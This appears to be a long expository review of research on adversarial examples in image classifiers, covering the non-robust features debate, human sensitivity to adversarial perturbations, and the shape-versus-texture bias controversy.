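| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% is stronger evidence than the higher score, because with fixed targets two rules fit the training set. A network could learn that images that look like cats are "deer", or that images with the faint pattern typical of deer are "deer". A network that had learned only the first rule would call every test cat "deer" and get nearly everything wrong. When the researchers scored the network against the shifted labels, it matched only 16.2% of them, so it had relied more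 on the faint patterns than on the visible animals.

In a training set made from CIFAR-10's dogs and cats, every image that looked like a cat was labeled "dog" and vice versa. Mądry reports that a network trained on this set reached 78% accuracy on correctly labeled images. A network that had learned from what people see would have scored close to zero.

Ilyas and colleagues also computed the perturbations against an adversarially trained network, which should depend much less on faint patterns. With fixed targets, a new network trained on those pictures scored 5.8% on the correct labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. It had learned the visible rule, as expected if the pictures contained no strongly predictive faint pattern. The original result also held on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set from other researchers, where accuracy was 44% with fixed targets and 55% with random ones.

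The procedure does not measure how much a network relies on such patterns when it learns from ordinary photographs. The perturbation shifts the patterns towards the target class until the first network strongly favours it, so they are probably more pronounced than in ordinary photographs. But they must also occur there, or the new network could not have used them on the test set. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that such patterns are common in medical images too.

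Nakkiran pointed out that someone who can imperceptibly change every training picture can make a classifier mislabel pictures without changing the training labels. If the cats keep the label "cat" but are given a faint pattern typical of deer, the classifier should learn to associate that pattern with "cat". By the paper's own figures, it would give such shifted answers 43.7% of the time, calling cats "bird" and dogs "deer".

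### Removing the faint patterns

If faint patterns make networks fragile, removing them from the training pictures should make networks less fragile, even with ordinary training. Ilyas and colleagues could not remove the patterns directly, so they used an adversarially trained network as a filter. Let g(x) be the values that this network computes from a picture x just before it chooses a label. For each training picture x, the researchers took another picture at random and gradually changed it into a picture x_r that made the distance

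‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖

as small as possible. The new picture received the label of x. The filter network could hardly distinguish the two pictures, but any feature that it did not use should still have come from the random starting picture, and so should not predict the label. The researchers call the result a "robustified" training set. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter.

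| Training method and pictures (CIFAR-10) | Ordinary accuracy | Under attack, length 0.25 | Under attack, length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training, robustified pictures | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, pictures filtered by an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

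The pictures filtered by an ordinary network mostly look like the random pictures they started from, so their labels are meaningless to a person. A network trained on them was still right 87.7% of the time. A network trained on the robustified pictures had some resistance to attack, even without adversarial training. As Engstrom and colleagues argue, this result rules out the idea that a particular architecture or optimiser produces fragile classifiers whatever the data. But the resistance was much weaker than adversarial training provides, and the reason for the gap became part of the later dispute.

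### Traces of visible features

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019), one of a set of comments on the paper published in the journal Distill, showed that the formal definition also covers features that have nothing mysterious about them. Suppose a feature is the sum of ear shape and 100 times the value of a speck that is unrelated to the label and normally varies by only 0.001. On ordinary pictures the speck contributes about 0.1, so the feature is almost the same as ear shape and just as useful. But lowering the speck's value by 0.02 lowers the feature by 2, enough to turn a typical cat's +1 into −1. The feature therefore meets the definition of useful and non-robust, although all of its usefulness comes from the ears.

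Engstrom and colleagues accepted the point about the definition but replied that such mixtures cannot explain the result with fixed targets. The perturbation would have changed only the speck and left the ears paired with the wrong label, so a network trained on those pictures would have failed on the test set. The experiment therefore supports a stronger claim than the definition expresses, and Goh considers a better definition an open problem.

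A second comment, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), raised a problem with the random targets. A random target is unrelated to the animal in the picture, but pushing each picture slightly towards its target might create a weak relation between the visible features and the new label, and a network could learn from that. Goh trained a linear classifier on only ten simple features that he could prove to be robust. With random targets, it reached 23.5% on the ordinary test pictures, so visible features may account for a fair part of the 63.3%. (Goh compares his figure with 88%, but that is the result for Restricted ImageNet.) With fixed targets, it reached only 6.8%, which is below chance. He concluded that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the accuracy in that version, which the researchers had designed partly to exclude such leakage.

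Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network merely copies the first one through its answers, a process called distillation. Engstrom and colleagues replied that copied weights cannot explain why the results held across architectures. The new network can copy the first one's choice of features, but that is their own explanation. If the first network had relied on features that did not help with new pictures, copying them would not have helped the new network either.

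### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran's perturbations exploit the peculiarities of a single network. At each step, he changed the picture to move the attacked network's output towards the target class while ten other networks, trained the same way from different starting weights, still classified it correctly. The final perturbations fooled the attacked network in 98.6% of cases, but a newly trained network in only 0.8%. Standard perturbations of the same size fooled the new network in 52.1% of cases.

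He then repeated the experiment with fixed targets. A network trained on his perturbations scored 2.5% on the correct labels and 75.9% on the shifted ones, so it had learned the visible rule, such as labelling cats "deer". Standard perturbations gave 23.7% and 40.4%, so in this replication the visible rule had more influence than the faint patterns. Limiting the size of the change in a different way, closer to the original experiment, gave 33.2% and 27.3%. Whether the network favours faint patterns over visible ones therefore depends on how the perturbations are made, but in every version with standard perturbations, the faint patterns taught it something about ordinary pictures.

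Nakkiran's other example has no useful faint pattern. A network has to tell all-white pictures from all-black ones, with slight noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. The network was robust after one pass through the training pictures. But once it had trained long enough to match 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel changed its answer for nearly every test picture. The fragility therefore came from memorising the wrong labels.

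Engstrom and colleagues replied that fixing every bug would still leave classifiers fragile, as long as useful features are themselves fragile. They also saw Nakkiran's result as support for their account of transfer. Ilyas and colleagues had trained five architectures on the fixed-target pictures, and perturbations from the original network most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from those pictures. Nakkiran's perturbations fit the same trend, because they don't transfer to other networks and networks trained on them learn nothing useful.

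### Useful for which kind of training?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object to calling these patterns useful. They argue that a truly useful feature should help a network whatever method it learns by, and they compared ordinary training on labels with three methods that learn features without labels:

- Contrastive learning teaches a network to recognise altered copies of the same picture.
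- Masked image modelling teaches it to fill in hidden parts.
- Diffusion training teaches it to remove added noise.

A simple linear classifier then learned the labels from the resulting features. The researchers divided each method's accuracy by its accuracy on the original pictures and took the lowest of the four ratios. On CIFAR-10, that ratio was 0.791 for robustified pictures and 0.307 for pictures with non-robust features. Perturbations also transferred well between architectures trained on labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training.

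This does not show that the patterns are absent from the data, because the original definition of "useful" is predictive of the label, and three of the four methods learn their features without labels. Each non-robust picture was also a clearly visible, unrelated photograph with faint changes on top. A network that has to fill in gaps or remove noise gains much more from representing the photograph than the faint changes. The result does undermine the idea that a network will pick up any predictive pattern in its pictures, since whether it does so depends on the task its designers set.

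The same paper questions how robust a network becomes after training on robustified pictures. Under stronger attacks than the original study used, accuracy for changes of length 0.5 was 18.9%, not far below the original 21.9%. When the attacks could instead change every pixel value by up to 4/255, accuracy fell to 12.4% in one test and lower in others.

### Interference between features

The superposition explanation places part of the weakness inside the network, where activating one feature also slightly activates any others whose directions overlap with it. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the value that the network reads for feature j as

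a_j + Σ a_i (v_j · v_i)

where a_j is the true strength of feature j, the sum runs over all other features, and v_j · v_i measures how much two directions overlap. In ordinary pictures few features are active at once, so the sum stays small. An adversary can activate many of them together. If "cat" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features and a perturbation raises each of those by 0.2, the network reads an extra 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 for "cat", although nothing cat-like has entered the picture.

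In small artificial networks, the formula's predicted perturbations closely matched the actual ones, with a similarity of at least 0.92 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Perturbations transferred between networks in 98% of cases when the networks arranged their features alike, but in only 5% when the arrangements differed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* also reports the predicted structure in image classifiers, most of which were given a narrow layer that forces features to overlap. It reports that in ResNet18, a strong attack activated 2.8 times as many features in the last group of layers as an unperturbed picture did.

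Stevinson and colleagues call superposition sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, and regard this account as complementary to the explanation by useful features. The results with relabelled pictures are harder to explain by interference alone. If a perturbation towards "deer" only activated unrelated features, a new network would learn nothing from it about real deer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* suggests that the perturbations combine useful parts of the network. That would explain the results, but the paper does not test it, and accepting it means accepting much of what Ilyas and colleagues claimed.

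### Telling the two kinds of perturbation apart

In January 2026, Crawford and colleagues proposed a way to measure how many perturbations are of each kind. They trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in random seed. A perturbation that changes a feature of the data should also change the outputs of these other networks, since they have probably learned the same feature, while one that exploits a peculiarity of the attacked network should hardly affect them. The researchers scored each perturbation by comparing the change in the other networks' outputs with the usual difference between pictures of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the other networks respond to the perturbed picture much as they would to a picture from the new class, and a score near 0 marks what the paper calls an adversarial bug.

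| Largest change to any number in the picture | Share of successful perturbations scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

Bugs were common among the smallest perturbations that fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. When larger perturbations were allowed, standard attacks almost always manipulated features. Both sides of the dispute were right about some perturbation sizes, although the researchers stress that there is probably no sharp boundary between bugs and features.

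Another test supports the distinction. Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured the perturbed pictures, as the network's designers had done with the training pictures. Standard perturbations still produced the target label 95.1% of the time, but with perturbations built by Nakkiran's method, the network returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time.

The two weaknesses also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that looks for weights that can be changed slightly without raising the loss much. It reduced the share of bugs among the smallest perturbations from 64.3% to 27.8%, but it did not make the features harder to manipulate. The average length of the smallest change that manipulated a feature stayed at 0.38, while adversarial training raised it to 1.61.

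Crawford and colleagues then tested a network that had been trained on the robustified pictures in the ordinary way. It was right on 84.5% of unperturbed pictures. Its accuracy fell to 42.2% when each number in a picture could change by up to 3/255, and to 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network at 8/255. The larger attack is much stronger than those in the original study, since a change of 8/255 in all 3,072 numbers has a length of about 1.7. The 2.0% therefore doesn't contradict the partial robustness that Ilyas and colleagues found, but it shows that this robustness falls quickly as the attack gets stronger.

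At 8/255, only 9.6% of the successful perturbations scored below 0.10, so most of them manipulated features. This did not support the obvious explanation, that robustified pictures protect against fragile features but not against bugs. When the researchers used the new network as the filter for another round of robustifying, the resulting pictures resembled those made with an ordinary network. Non-robust features had apparently reappeared, even though the robustified pictures were supposed to contain none that predicted the label.

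Crawford and colleagues propose that robust features are partly built out of non-robust ones, an idea they take from *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*. A picture that contains a robust feature would then also contain its non-robust components, and a network trained in the ordinary way can use those components alone. On this view, no training set determines by itself which features a network will learn, because that also depends on how the network processes the pictures. The robustified pictures came from a network that had learned to ignore small changes, but training a new network on them did not give it the same tendency.

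## Whether people respond to the same faint patterns

If a perturbation towards "deer" carries real information about deer, as the relabelled pictures suggest, human vision might pick up a little of it too, since it has also learned from natural scenes. That would contradict the assumption in the story about the planet Erm that people get nothing from the patterns networks use. Several groups have tested for this effect by showing people perturbed pictures and checking whether their answers shift in the same direction as a network's.

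### A glimpse of a cat

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed 38 people pictures for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), each followed by a burst of random high-contrast patterns. In each session people chose between two categories (cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage). People make mistakes at that speed even with ordinary pictures, so a small extra effect can show up in their error rate. The researchers left out pictures of pets on large green lawns because nearly all of those showed dogs.

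The researchers computed each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, and put a layer in front of the networks that blurs a picture much as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. The perturbation could change each number in a picture by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. A change that large is visible on a screen, but someone with unlimited time would generally still recognise a cat as a cat. For comparison, the researchers also flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps the amount of noise the same but breaks its alignment with the picture. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two other networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures, while the unflipped ones succeeded 57% to 89% of the time.

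People made more errors with the unflipped perturbations. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which reports the same data, puts the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. Not everyone showed the difference; accuracy was lower with the unflipped perturbation in 61 of 91 cases, counting each person once for every pair of categories they worked on.

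An aligned perturbation might also hide a dog's snout better than a flipped one, which would cause errors without making the picture look more like a cat. Elsayed and colleagues therefore included pictures for which both answers were wrong, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" in a session on cats and dogs. Hiding parts of an aeroplane should not favour "dog" over "cat". People still chose the targeted category more than half the time for all three pairs when these pictures were perturbed by up to 40 levels.

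Some of the extra errors may nevertheless have occurred because the perturbation hid useful parts of the animal, a possibility that Veerabadran and colleagues accept. In a version of the cat-and-dog test without a time limit, people got 13.5% of the perturbed pictures wrong, compared with 8.9% of those with the flipped perturbation.

### Which omelette looks more like a cat?

Veerabadran and colleagues then used much smaller perturbations, which changed each pixel value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels, and let people look as long as they liked. They showed two versions of the same picture side by side and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. Both versions showed the same object, so people could not choose between them based on the object alone. In two of the three experiments, the object had nothing to do with the question. About 390 people took part in each experiment.

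| The two versions of the picture | How far above 50% people chose the predicted one | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed towards its own category, or away from it | 3–5 points | One may just look sharper |
| Perturbed towards another category, or with the same perturbation mirrored | 5–7 points | One looks more distorted |
| Perturbed towards one wrong category, or towards another | 5–7 points | The question seems nonsensical |

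The last comparison is the most convincing. People were sometimes asked to pick the more cat-like version of an omelette picture, for example, and sometimes the more truck-like one. Someone who always picked the sharper or more distorted version would agree with the networks on one question and disagree on the other, and so would score 50%. The researchers also checked the mirrored perturbations separately and found that people's choices did not follow how distorted the pictures looked.

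Even with a perturbation of 2 levels, people in the last experiment picked the predicted version 52% of the time. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, report that people typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. An effect this small can be detected only in the combined choices of hundreds of people, not in one person's, since 100 coin tosses give at least 52 heads about 38% of the time. The effect grew with the size of the perturbation, as one would expect if it is real.

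Some of the sensitivity that people share with networks could be to slight changes in contours, a cue that people use anyway. In a further experiment, Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations from convolutional networks with those from self-attention networks, which divide a picture into patches and relate every patch to every other. People more often chose the version from the self-attention networks. These perturbations followed edges more closely, and people's choices correlated weakly (0.16) with the difference in edge strength. The researchers give a broader explanation, that people and networks are both sensitive to complex statistical regularities in natural images.

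### Guessing what a machine would call it

Zhou and Firestone (*Humans can decipher adversarial images*, 2019) tested whether people can guess the label that a network gives to a strange picture. Most of their pictures contained plainly visible patterns, not faint ones. Other researchers had evolved 48 of them so that a network would confidently classify them as familiar objects, such as a round golden blob as a "bagel". When people had to choose between the network's label and a random one, they chose the network's 74% of the time. When they chose from all 48 labels, 88% of people agreed with the network more often than chance. The figure was 90% when they were simply asked "What is this?"

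Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that the last two figures count people rather than answers. Guessing gives an average of one match across the 48 pictures, so someone who matched the network on only two counted as agreeing with it. A person guessing at random would have a 26% chance of at least two matches and a 37% chance of exactly one. Since the method also counts half of the people with one match, it would give 45% agreement even if everyone guessed. On average, people matched the network on only about 10% of the pictures, compared with 2% for guessing, and none of the 335 people matched it on half or more.

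The two calculations are consistent. The gap between 88% and 45% shows some agreement, and the 10% shows that the agreement was weak.

Dujmović and colleagues also looked for the source of the remaining agreement. One picture, which the network labelled "volcano", contained a fluorescent orange curve. They offered people "volcano" along with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which suit such a curve about as well. Across ten such pictures, agreement was 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. When the alternatives were random, agreement was 49.8%. In another experiment, agreement fell below chance when the researchers chose less recognisable pictures with the same network labels. They also generated pictures resembling television static, and people did no better than chance on any of them.

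The researchers chose the competing labels because they fitted the pictures, so some drop was inevitable. But the network had given its chosen label more than 99% confidence with all 1,000 labels available, including the competing ones. People could apparently use the orange curve to narrow down the options, while the network could use it to single out one.

These results bear only indirectly on faint patterns. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubt that people could see a gibbon in a well-known picture of a panda with tiny changes to every pixel, and suggest that the limits of human eyes and computer screens may be the reason. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight cannot be the main reason people and networks differ, because networks also fail after changes to an object's colour or pose, which people can see perfectly well.

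### Perturbing a network that ignores faint patterns

If adversarial training makes real networks nearly stop using faint patterns, as it does in the two-cue example, an adversary has to fool them by changing something a person would also notice. Perturbations computed from these networks should then affect people much more than those computed from ordinary networks do.

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed people a picture for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine categories, including dog, cat, frog and bird. With perturbations of length 30 from an adversarially trained network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Within the same length limit, perturbations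 from an ordinary network had almost no effect, and neither did blending in part of a real photograph from the target category. Showing the picture for as little as 100 or as long as 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often the perturbations disrupted people's answers.

These perturbations are small compared with the typical distance between two photographs, which is about 130 on the same scale, but they are not faint. Each picture contains 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, so a change of length 30, spread evenly, alters each number by 30 / √150,528 = 0.077, or about 20 of the 255 levels. The CIFAR-10 perturbations of Ilyas and colleagues altered each number by about two levels. It is therefore debatable whether the people were fooled. If most viewers see a dog in the changed picture, it has arguably become a picture of a dog, in which case the network and the viewers are both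 right.

The experiment is still evidence that adversarial training moves a network towards features people respond to. The match is incomplete, since people typically needed perturbations about twice as strong as a network did. The ordinary network's lack of effect does not contradict the omelette experiments, because a shift of a few percentage points between two nearly identical pictures would hardly show up when people name a clearly visible object. Elsayed and colleagues had also computed their perturbations from ten networks together, which probably favours features that many networks share over the peculiarities of one. They noticed informally that a cat perturbed towards "dog" looked less dog-like when they used fewer networks.

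Gaziv and DiCarlo later worked with Talbot, Kreiman and others on a practical use of the same method. *L-WISE* (Talbot et al., 2024) used an adversarially trained network to strengthen the correct category in a picture, and people then recognised animals more accurately. The team also taught beginners to classify moths, skin lesions and tissue samples, mostly under random Greek names that gave no clues. The beginners started with easy, strengthened pictures and moved on to harder, less altered ones. On unaltered test pictures, their margin above chance was 33% to 72% larger than that of people who had trained on ordinary pictures. (If chance were 25% and ordinary training brought someone to 50%, a 33% larger margin would mean about 58%.) Both the perturbations and the order of the pictures contributed to this gain. For one moth species, the perturbation enlarged the distinctive spots on the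 wings, a feature that people can see and name.

More recent work gives some further support to the contrast between robust and standard networks. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) reports it for networks that predict activity in human brain areas responding to faces, bodies and scenes, although the effect of such perturbations on the brain itself is unknown. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports an informal observation that when perturbations of at most 8/255 fooled another type of robust classifier, they quite often changed what people saw in a similar way.

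### Where robust networks and people disagree

People and adversarially trained networks may respond to some of the same changes but still categorize pictures differently. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested this with four such networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026). They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the networks disagreed, with one favouring "lion", for instance, and the other "container ship". Ten people then chose between the same two labels for each picture.

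Each of the four networks matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures made with it. The average was bound to be about 50%, because exactly one of the two networks used for each picture had to match the person's choice. However, no network stood out from the others. One that categorised pictures as people do would have reached about 86%, roughly the rate at which the majority of the other viewers predicted a person's choice.

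Seventeen other adversarially trained networks, which were not used to make the pictures, provide a fairer measure of the general gap between networks and people. On average, they agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks that withstood attacks better did not reliably agree with people more often.

Reznik and colleagues explain that this is compatible with the earlier findings because adversarial training keeps a network's answers stable close to its training photographs, but does not directly determine where the boundary between two categories runs farther away. The generated pictures were farther away, and people still often agreed about them.

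### Noticing a pattern and relying on it

The omelette experiments are good evidence that the patterns affect people's choices, though much less than they affect a network's. At 2 levels, people chose the predicted version 52% of the time, while a network that the researchers had not used to compute the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. The odds are 1.08 to 1 for people and 5.8 to 1 for the network, and their natural logarithms are 0.08 and 1.76. Independent pieces of evidence add up on this logarithmic scale, so the perturbation counted for roughly twenty times as much in the network's choice as in people's. Lapses of attention probably account for a small part of the difference.

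When people classified a single perturbed picture, they made relatively few errors even at 16 levels, because they based their answers on the visible object. The question about omelettes also concerned resemblance, which is weaker than category membership. Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, a distinction that a classifier cannot make when it must choose a label.

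To find out whether people rely on faint patterns to recognise objects, researchers would have to remove the patterns from ordinary photographs and see whether recognition became slower or less accurate. Adding a pattern shows only that it can influence a choice when little else does. But Mądry's argument is compatible with people responding to the patterns. If a network gives a faint pattern typical of deer sufficiently more weight than a person does, adding that pattern to a photograph of a cat can make the network classify it as a deer while the person still sees a cat.

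## Shape against texture

People hardly notice the faint patterns in adversarial perturbations, but they easily see textures such as fur or elephant skin. Researchers can therefore use textures to test which of two visible cues a person or a network relies on. The best-known comparison, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), used images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People nearly always named the shape, while networks more often named the texture. Later researchers have questioned the images, the scoring and the conclusion.

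### A cat with elephant skin

Convolutional networks could still classify pictures whose shapes had been scrambled, and they did badly on sketches, which have shapes but no textures. These findings did not fit what many researchers believed at the time, which was that the networks recognise objects by combining edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and parts into whole shapes.

Geirhos and colleagues made pictures for which the two accounts predict different answers. A cue-conflict image combines the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline and elephant skin. They produced these images by style transfer, which uses the feature detectors inside a trained network. If F_i(p) is the response of detector i at position p, the texture of a picture is summarised by the numbers

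G_ij = Σ F_i(p) · F_j(p)

where the sum runs over all positions. These numbers record which local patterns tend to occur together, but not where they occur. The program adjusts an image until its numbers match those of the elephant skin, while the detectors' responses at each position stay close to those for the cat.

The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures, covering 16 categories. For objects without a typical surface, such as bottles, the texture picture showed many of them side by side. They made five images for each of the 256 combinations of shape and texture, 1,280 in total. In 80 of these, the shape and texture came from the same category, leaving 1,200 in which they conflicted. All four networks in the study classified every original photograph and texture correctly. ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, assigned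 81.4% to "Indian elephant" when shown only the elephant skin and 71.1% to "tabby cat" when shown only the cat. For the cat with elephant skin, its top prediction was "Indian elephant", at 63.9%.

Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of noise, and then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. The score, called shape bias after the psychologists' term for children's preference, is

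shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

where N_shape counts the answers that match the shape and N_texture those that match the texture. Other answers do not count. If a network calls 30 of 100 elephant-skinned cats "cat", 50 "elephant" and 20 something else, its shape bias is 30 / 80 = 37.5%.

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
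| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylised images | 81% |

### Training on repainted photographs

The last row comes from an attempt to change the preference. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every photograph in ImageNet in the style of a randomly chosen painting and kept its label. A repainted cat might have the outline of a cat and the brushstrokes of a seascape, so its texture no longer helps to predict the label. In the earlier example with ears and fur, a few pictures on which the two rules disagreed were enough to change which rule a learner used, and stylised training supplies more than a million such pictures.

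A network can classify many ordinary ImageNet photographs from small patches, without using overall shape, but it can classify few stylised images this way. BagNets resemble ResNet-50 but collect their evidence from small patches and cannot relate distant parts of a picture to each other. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet had the right label among its top five answers for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for a normal ResNet-50. When both networks were trained and tested on stylised images, the figures were 10.0% and 79.0%.

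Features learned from stylised images also worked fairly well on ordinary photographs (82.6%), whereas those learned from ordinary photographs mostly failed on stylised images (16.4%). The stylised network was more accurate under nearly every kind of distortion, such as added noise or low contrast, but not under blur. It was not trained on any of these distortions. Training on both kinds of image, then further on ordinary ones, slightly raised accuracy on ordinary photographs, from 76.1% to 76.7%.

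### Where the preference for texture came from

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, began by asking whether shape is harder for a network to learn than texture. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images with conflicting cues, once with shape labels and once with texture labels. The fairest of their three image sets used Navon figures, which are large letters made of small copies of another letter. The same 26 letters serve as shapes and as textures, so neither task is harder in principle. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet learned the large letter from fewer examples and in less time. The preference for texture therefore seemed to come from training on ImageNet rather than from the architecture.

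One cause of the texture bias was random cropping, a standard form of data augmentation. The training program cuts a random piece out of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. Such a piece may show a cat's flank without its ears or outline, but the label is still "cat". When the researchers always used a crop from the centre of the photograph instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, and that of three other networks rose by 5 to 9 percentage points.

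Other kinds of augmentation had a larger effect when combined. The table shows the results as the researchers added them one by one to the training of a ResNet-50.

| Training | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Also random colour changes, blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
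| Also no crops below 64% of the picture | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Also stronger changes and longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The network became better at recognising shapes and worse at recognising textures. Its accuracy on human-drawn sketches rose from 22.4% to 30.5%, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by more than five percentage points, perhaps because texture is useful there. ImageNet has many dog breeds with much the same shape, and in Parkhi and colleagues' experiments with pets, adding fur to the face rule had slightly improved accuracy.

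Architecture had less effect on shape bias. Networks that did better on ImageNet tended to have a slightly higher shape bias, but networks modelled on the visual system, and others that used self-attention instead of convolution, had about the same texture bias as the rest. The later layers of a network contained more information about shape than its answers reflected, so a network that classified an image by texture may still have encoded its shape.

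### Objections to the pictures

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, reversed the original title and raised three objections to the experiment:

- The "textures" contain more than texture. They bring their colours with them, and a texture made of many chairs still has legs and backs in it, which are small shapes.
- Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object. A network that adds up local evidence from all over the picture gets far more of it for the texture than for the shape.
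- People answered by clicking on icons, which were silhouettes of the objects. Someone unsure whether to go by shape or texture had 16 shapes to look at while deciding.

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, removed the texture outside the object's outline and retested 86 networks. The score rose consistently and substantially, about as much as it does after stylised training. Since the object's shape was the same, the score must depend on more than how well a network uses shape. A good part of the low scores came from background texture.

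The effect of the icons is harder to judge because Burgert and colleagues' own experiment, which used written names, had no cue-conflict images.

There is also the question of whether people could recognise the textures at all. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to name the shape in some images and the texture in others. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

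κ = (P − P_chance) / (1 − P_chance)

where P is the share of pairs of people who give the same answer and P_chance is the share expected from guessing. Kappa was 0.73 for the shapes in the original images but only 0.29 for the textures. If people spread their answers evenly over 16 categories, these values would mean that two people agreed on about 75% of the shapes and 33% of the textures.

This makes the human figure of 95.9% weaker evidence of a preference for shape, because a person who cannot tell what a texture is supposed to be has only the shape to go by. In some other images the shape was hard to see, such as a keyboard that almost disappears under elephant skin. Geirhos and colleagues had themselves noted that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

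### Objections to the score

Shape bias is a ratio, so it leaves out how often an observer recognises anything. Kim and colleagues describe a model that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2%. Its shape bias is 80%, the same as a model with 80% and 20%. A model's score can also rise because it has become worse at recognising textures. This seems to happen when engineers store a network's values with fewer bits to save memory. Under strong compression of this kind, shape bias rose while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell.

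Another objection is that a network trained on ImageNet chooses among 1,000 labels, but the test considers only a short list of categories. If the network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", the test may record "cat". Kim and colleagues found that networks named the shape in 20% of the images and the texture in 30% with the short list, but only 4% and 21% with all the labels. On these averages, the shape bias would be 40% with the short list and 16% without it. The short list thus makes the recorded answers less faithful to the networks' first choices, but it cannot explain why networks appeared to favour texture, because it raises the measured shape bias.

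The replacement test, called REFINED-BIAS, shows each cue on its own. It has 6,000 images in 20 categories. People judged that shape is the more telling cue in ten of them, including clocks and hourglasses, and texture in the other ten, including strawberries and brain coral. Agreement among people was much better, with a kappa of 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. The score uses the network's full ranking of labels:

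sensitivity = average of 1 / r

where r is the rank of the correct label. If the correct labels for three images come first, second and hundredth, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01) / 3 ≈ 0.50. Each network gets one sensitivity for shape and one for texture, and its shape preference is the first divided by the sum of the two.

An ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on this test, or practically none, compared with 0.77 on the original images. Adversarial training raised shape preference on the original images more than methods meant to teach shape did. On the new images, it did not significantly change the preference, and it did not make networks more sensitive to either cue. Kim and colleagues also found that, among networks with the same architecture but different training methods, the more accurate ones tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture, so greater sensitivity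 to one cue need not reduce sensitivity to the other.

The new test also has a weakness. Its shape pictures and texture pictures come from different categories, so the measured preference compares, for example, how well a network recognises a clock from its shape with how well it recognises a strawberry from its surface. The result depends on which categories the researchers chose, and it does not show which cue the network would follow if one picture contained both.

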